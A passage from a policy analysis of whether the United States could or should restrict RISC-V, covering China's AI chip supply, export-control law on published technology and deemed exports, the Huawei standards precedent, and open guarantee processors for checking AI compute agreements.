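The United States has even less control over the software that Chinese companies write for their own chips. T-Head open-sourced the software for its Zhenwu chips in July 2026, according to *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026). This may attract programmers, though Nvidia's CUDA has had many more years of development. CUDA now works with RISC-V CPUs, so a Chinese RISC-V CPU could run a server of Nvidia GPUs, but the buyer would still need the GPUs.

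At the last step, the data centre, the main problem is getting enough chips. Wu said that a single cluster could hold 500,000 V900s. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (2026) reports that Alibaba also wants more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032. If each accelerator needed 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20 gigawatts could power 10 million of them. At that scale, a good design is of little use without factories that can make millions of working chips.

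### How much computing power China can get

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide, sellers can withhold physical chips, and officials can count the chips and measure their performance. The supply chain also runs through very few companies. None of this applies to the RISC-V specification, which anyone can copy without the government noticing. The paper also warns that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, so chip controls may become less effective over time.

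Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how much difference the factories could make. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing power through American cloud companies. In the second, Washington stops chip smuggling, restricts rentals and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200.

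| US policy | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American cloud companies | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Under strict enforcement, fast growth in Chinese production would shrink the American lead by more than two-thirds. Strict enforcement would more than triple the lead if Chinese production stayed weak. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and Rhodium expects something in between. They don't cover whether RISC-V could help China expand production, but it probably wouldn't help much, because an instruction set doesn't reduce manufacturing defects or supply HBM.

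China can also get chips with American approval. The United States approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee cited in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The buyers included companies on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms. The approved total is almost twice the number of V900s in Alibaba's largest planned cluster.

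Not every approved sale leads to a delivery. In June 2026 Bernstein Research projected that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about 50%. But if a large part of the approved chips arrive, licensing decisions will have given China far more computing power than RISC-V plausibly could have so far.

### If Chinese factories catch up

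Critics of RISC-V can reply that the factory gap will not last forever. If SMIC could make chips as good and as cheap as TSMC's, design and software would determine whose products were better, and years of work on RISC-V might then become an advantage.

It is reasonable to worry that an open instruction set weakens export controls on CPUs. In its work on CPU controls, CSET recommended that BIS consider restricting licences for instruction sets and core designs, because exporting them might undermine the controls on finished chips. Such a rule would not cover the RISC-V specification, but it might block core designs from American vendors such as SiFive, in which case Chinese companies would have to rely on their own.

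The reply is weaker for AI accelerators. Huawei and Alibaba already design them without a shared instruction set and use design to make up for weaker factories. The V900, for example, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which need less circuitry and memory than 16-bit ones, and Alibaba plans to connect the chips in very large clusters.

RISC-V might help smaller Chinese companies more than large ones. Huawei can afford to write and tune software for a private instruction set, but a start-up may not be able to. If several start-ups adopted the standard matrix instructions that RISC-V International is developing, they could share much of that work. But they would still compete with Huawei and Alibaba for a limited supply of Chinese factory capacity and HBM.

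## Whether the United States could restrict RISC-V, and at what cost

US export law can restrict a RISC-V processor design from an American company such as SiFive much more easily than RISC-V itself. SiFive's design is private American technology, so BIS can require a licence to export it. A Swiss organisation has already published the RISC-V specification free online. Proposals to restrict RISC-V therefore mostly concern the Americans who help write it.

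### The published specification

BIS can require licences only for items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations. BIS's *Part 734* covers almost everything in the United States and everything of American origin abroad, but excludes published technology and software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, information counts as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. As the rules stood in August 2026, an American could therefore send the published RISC-V manual to Huawei without an export licence, even though Huawei is on the Entity List.

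BIS could narrow this exclusion. It already controls some encryption software even after publication, as well as published computer files that a machine tool can use to make a gun. Part 734 describes how far the government has used its export authority without defining the limits of that authority, so a further exception for instruction sets is conceivable.

Restricting RISC-V would achieve very little, because Chinese companies have had copies of the manual for years and RISC-V International could keep publishing new versions from Switzerland. Both CSET and CSIS conclude that the United States cannot stop it from doing so. Such rules can also be awkward. Under the encryption exception, encryption source code printed in a book is free of export controls, but the same code in an electronic file may not be.

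Unpublished processor designs, by contrast, stay under the regulations in any country. But if an American company released its core design as open source, that design would normally count as published too.

### American participants

CSET considers a control on the activities of "US persons" the only clear option for BIS. The House Select Committee on the CCP wanted to require licences for joint work with China, and argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already authorises this. BIS's 2022 limits on servicing chipmaking equipment work in a similar way.

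A rule of this kind regulates what people do, so it might cover work on a document that will later be public. It would apply to the American organisations on RISC-V International's board and the American engineers who draft specifications, but not to Chinese or European members, who could continue without them.

The effect of a licence requirement would depend heavily on its wording. Chinese organisations hold so many seats on the technical steering committee that almost any of its work could count as working with China. BIS might approve most applications and use them mainly to learn who is sharing what, which was one of the select committee's aims. Even so, companies would have to wait for a licence before joining a discussion, and some would probably stay away.

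### Deemed exports

Warner's proposal relies on a different power, BIS's authority over the release of controlled technology to foreign nationals in the United States. Part 734 treats such a release, called a "deemed export," as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Technology can be released through a document, a conversation or an inspection of equipment. The controls also apply abroad, so explaining a controlled chip design to a Chinese citizen in Zurich would count as a re-export to China.

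The deemed-export rule is a poor fit for Warner's concern because it depends on citizenship, and he was worried about employers. Under the rule, a conversation with a Chinese citizen who works for Google would count as an export to China. One with a Canadian who works for Huawei would count as an export to Canada, so BIS would need the Entity List, which names companies, to restrict it.

The rule also applies only to technology that is subject to the regulations. Since July 2024, BIS has exempted much of what engineers tell each other while they write a standard. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and “Standards-Related Activities* lists three conditions for the exemption:

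- The release is for a "standards-related activity", which includes developing, interpreting and implementing a standard.
- The technology is not on the Commerce Control List, or falls under one of a few permitted entries.
- The standard is public, or its developers intend to publish it.

RISC-V specifications clearly meet the last condition, and work on them should meet the first. Whether a conversation meets the second depends on what the engineers disclose. The permitted entries cover some encryption and spacecraft technology, and technology that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, which is a low level of control. A discussion of what a new instruction should do would probably qualify, but an engineer who explained how to build an accelerator above the performance threshold would probably still need a licence.

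Deemed-export authority therefore adds little where Warner wants to use it. It already covers disclosures of advanced chip designs, but BIS would have to withdraw part of its exemption to apply it to ordinary work on RISC-V.

### The Commerce Department's review

In April 2024 Reuters saw a letter in which the Commerce Department told lawmakers it was reviewing the national security implications of China's work on RISC-V (Free Malaysia Today, *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology*, 2024). The department wrote that it was considering "appropriate actions under the trade authorities" (heise online, *Against China*). It also promised to be careful not to harm American companies in international RISC-V groups (South China Morning Post, *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*).

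News searches up to December 2026 found no published outcome of the department's review. CSIS mentioned the review in 2025 without giving a result. When Warner asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to act in September 2025, he did not mention the review. The summary of the chip rule that BIS issued in November 2026 does not mention RISC-V, though the rule amends Part 734. The department may have finished its review privately or dropped it.

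The standards exemption of July 2024 came three months after the letter and moved policy in the opposite direction from what the lawmakers wanted. It was not a response to the RISC-V review, since BIS had been working on the problem since 2019.

### The Huawei precedent

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. The resulting licence requirement could cover technical information shared in a standards meeting. Six days later BIS issued a temporary licence that let American companies keep working on 5G mobile standards alongside Huawei.

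In June 2020, BIS allowed companies to release some low-level technology to Huawei in standards organisations, but companies complained that the definitions still discouraged them from taking part. They stopped sharing information in some international bodies because other organisations on the Entity List were members, and standards bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings (BIS 2024).

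In September 2022 BIS extended the permission to other listed organisations, but only those listed under one section of the regulations. This left out more than 400 that it had added under other provisions since mid-2020. One organisation expected its legal department to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. In July 2024 BIS stopped relying on permissions and removed qualifying standards work from the scope of the regulations. It concluded that the danger of losing American leadership in standards "far outweighs" the risk of releasing low-level technology.

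BIS describes a milder effect than CSET, which says the controls forced American firms out of standards bodies. According to BIS, companies had a licence for 5G work within a week but often held back out of uncertainty. This makes the precedent more worrying for RISC-V, because even a narrow licence requirement might drive Americans away if their lawyers found it easier to advise skipping a meeting than to work out which conversations were legal.

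The select committee wants to control the joint work on RISC-V itself, whereas BIS never meant to keep Americans out of telecom standards and spent five years undoing that side effect.

### Whether a restriction would backfire

CSET expects that China would keep developing RISC-V without American help if the United States restricted it, because RISC-V is so important to China's plans for self-reliance. American companies would lose their influence over the standard. Start-ups might move abroad, and larger companies might return to a proprietary instruction set that suits their products less well. Chinese designers could gain an advantage over American ones.

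ITIF thinks the standard would probably split into an American version and a global one. Companies that write compilers and other software tools would serve the larger global market first. American chipmakers would have to design for both versions or give up sales abroad.

The prediction about start-ups is plausible, since RISC-V International left Delaware over similar worries and ITIF reports that many other standards bodies have moved overseas for the same reason. The prediction that larger companies would go back to Arm is less convincing. The select committee proposed requiring licences to work with China, which would not stop Nvidia or Qualcomm from making RISC-V chips. Arm decides what goes into its instruction set, so a company that left RISC-V because it had lost its vote would not get one at Arm and would have to pay Arm for a licence.

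bunniestudios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V* is a 2023 open letter to President Biden from Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an American engineer who designs and sells electronics. His products use VexRiscv, a RISC-V processor design developed in the European Union, and he shares his improvements with other users. A broad restriction might cut him off from that exchange while Chinese companies could still download VexRiscv.

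Huang compared policing an established standard to keeping a published book away from America's enemies. He also argued that Americans have a First Amendment right to share ideas, even if others benefit. He warned that universities might stop teaching RISC-V for fear of accidentally teaching someone from a sanctioned organisation. Universities should not need to worry about this under the current rules, which exclude what they teach in their regular courses, but a new rule on US persons might not have the same exclusion.

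CSIS and ITIF dispute the assumption, common among supporters of a restriction, that Americans give away valuable secrets in RISC-V meetings. They argue that companies compete on their implementations, which they keep private. Because RISC-V is free, a company that put a secret into the standard would give it to every competitor. ITIF cites Intel's Pentium and AMD's Athlon, which used nearly identical versions of x86 but had radically different internal designs.

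This answer is good on trade secrets but weaker on know-how. ITIF also warns that if Americans left, they would no longer understand why particular instructions were designed as they were, and Chinese companies would gain an advantage in hardware design. If the working groups' discussions are that useful to Americans, they must also be of some use to the Chinese engineers who attend them now. Both sides gain less from attending because the groups' archives are public.

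Shared software probably helps Chinese companies more than the discussions do. Alibaba's T-Head, for example, helped found the RISE software project. But RISE produces open-source software, which the regulations generally treat as published. To stop Chinese companies from benefiting, Washington would have to restrict what Americans contribute to Linux and widely used compilers. American RISC-V companies need the same software, so the restrictions would hurt them too.

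Warnings about lost American leadership rarely include a measurement of the loss. ITIF cites an estimate that RISC-V could account for a quarter of the system-on-chip market by 2030, and CSIS cites a forecast that RISC-V revenue will grow by 33% a year from 2022 to 2027. Neither figure measures how much American companies would lose by leaving RISC-V's committees. The evidence of harm that BIS describes is mostly testimony, including nine comments on its 2022 rule.

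A better test would compare American companies' share of 5G patents and equipment sales before and after 2019. The case for a restriction has a similar gap, because the House Select Committee on the CCP did not estimate how much a licence requirement would slow Chinese chip design.

Both the select committee and its critics want more American work on RISC-V, which the government could encourage without a new export control. CSET and Huang want the government to support American RISC-V companies. CSIS suggests using RISC-V in Defense Department chip projects and giving the National Institute of Standards and Technology more money for standards work.

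### Open chips for checking AI agreements

Open processor designs might also help governments control AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes attaching a small "guarantee processor" to each AI accelerator. It would check a developer's use of the accelerator against agreed rules, for example by counting the operations in a training run. It could then sign a certificate of compliance without revealing the developer's model. A sealed enclosure would show signs of tampering or permanently disable the accelerator if someone tried to open it.

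Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source because rival countries would have to trust the same device. A secret design could hide a way to spy on the user or switch off the chip. Nvidia would not want to publish the design of a whole accelerator, but a guarantee processor can be small and separate enough to publish without exposing trade secrets. Inspectors could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips.

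Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the processor on an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both are "roots of trust", security components that check that a device runs only approved software. OpenTitan, which Google helped to found, uses a RISC-V core. Inspectors need an open implementation, which an open instruction set doesn't guarantee. But RISC-V makes an open implementation easier to publish, because designers don't need permission to use the instruction set.

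Petrie and Aarne also consider reprogramming the RISC-V controllers already inside Nvidia's GPUs, some of which have access to everything on the chip. This would avoid the wait for new hardware, but it would require Nvidia's help, and outsiders would find it harder to check software running on a proprietary chip.

The technology is not ready for a treaty. A prototype measures power use, but Ansari says on-chip counting of operations still needs research and development. Putting all enforcement in one processor also creates a single point of failure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built guarantee processors into new accelerators, those accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development.

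A guarantee processor also limits only the accelerators that have one. Petrie and Aarne think that third parties might add one to existing machines, perhaps by replacing the network card, but the owner would still have to allow it. The United States could require Nvidia to install guarantee processors in the chips it exports, but it could not make Huawei install them in Ascend chips. China would have to agree to that, and its engineers would want to inspect the design first. If the design used RISC-V, a rule that stopped Americans from working with Chinese engineers on RISC-V could hinder that inspection.
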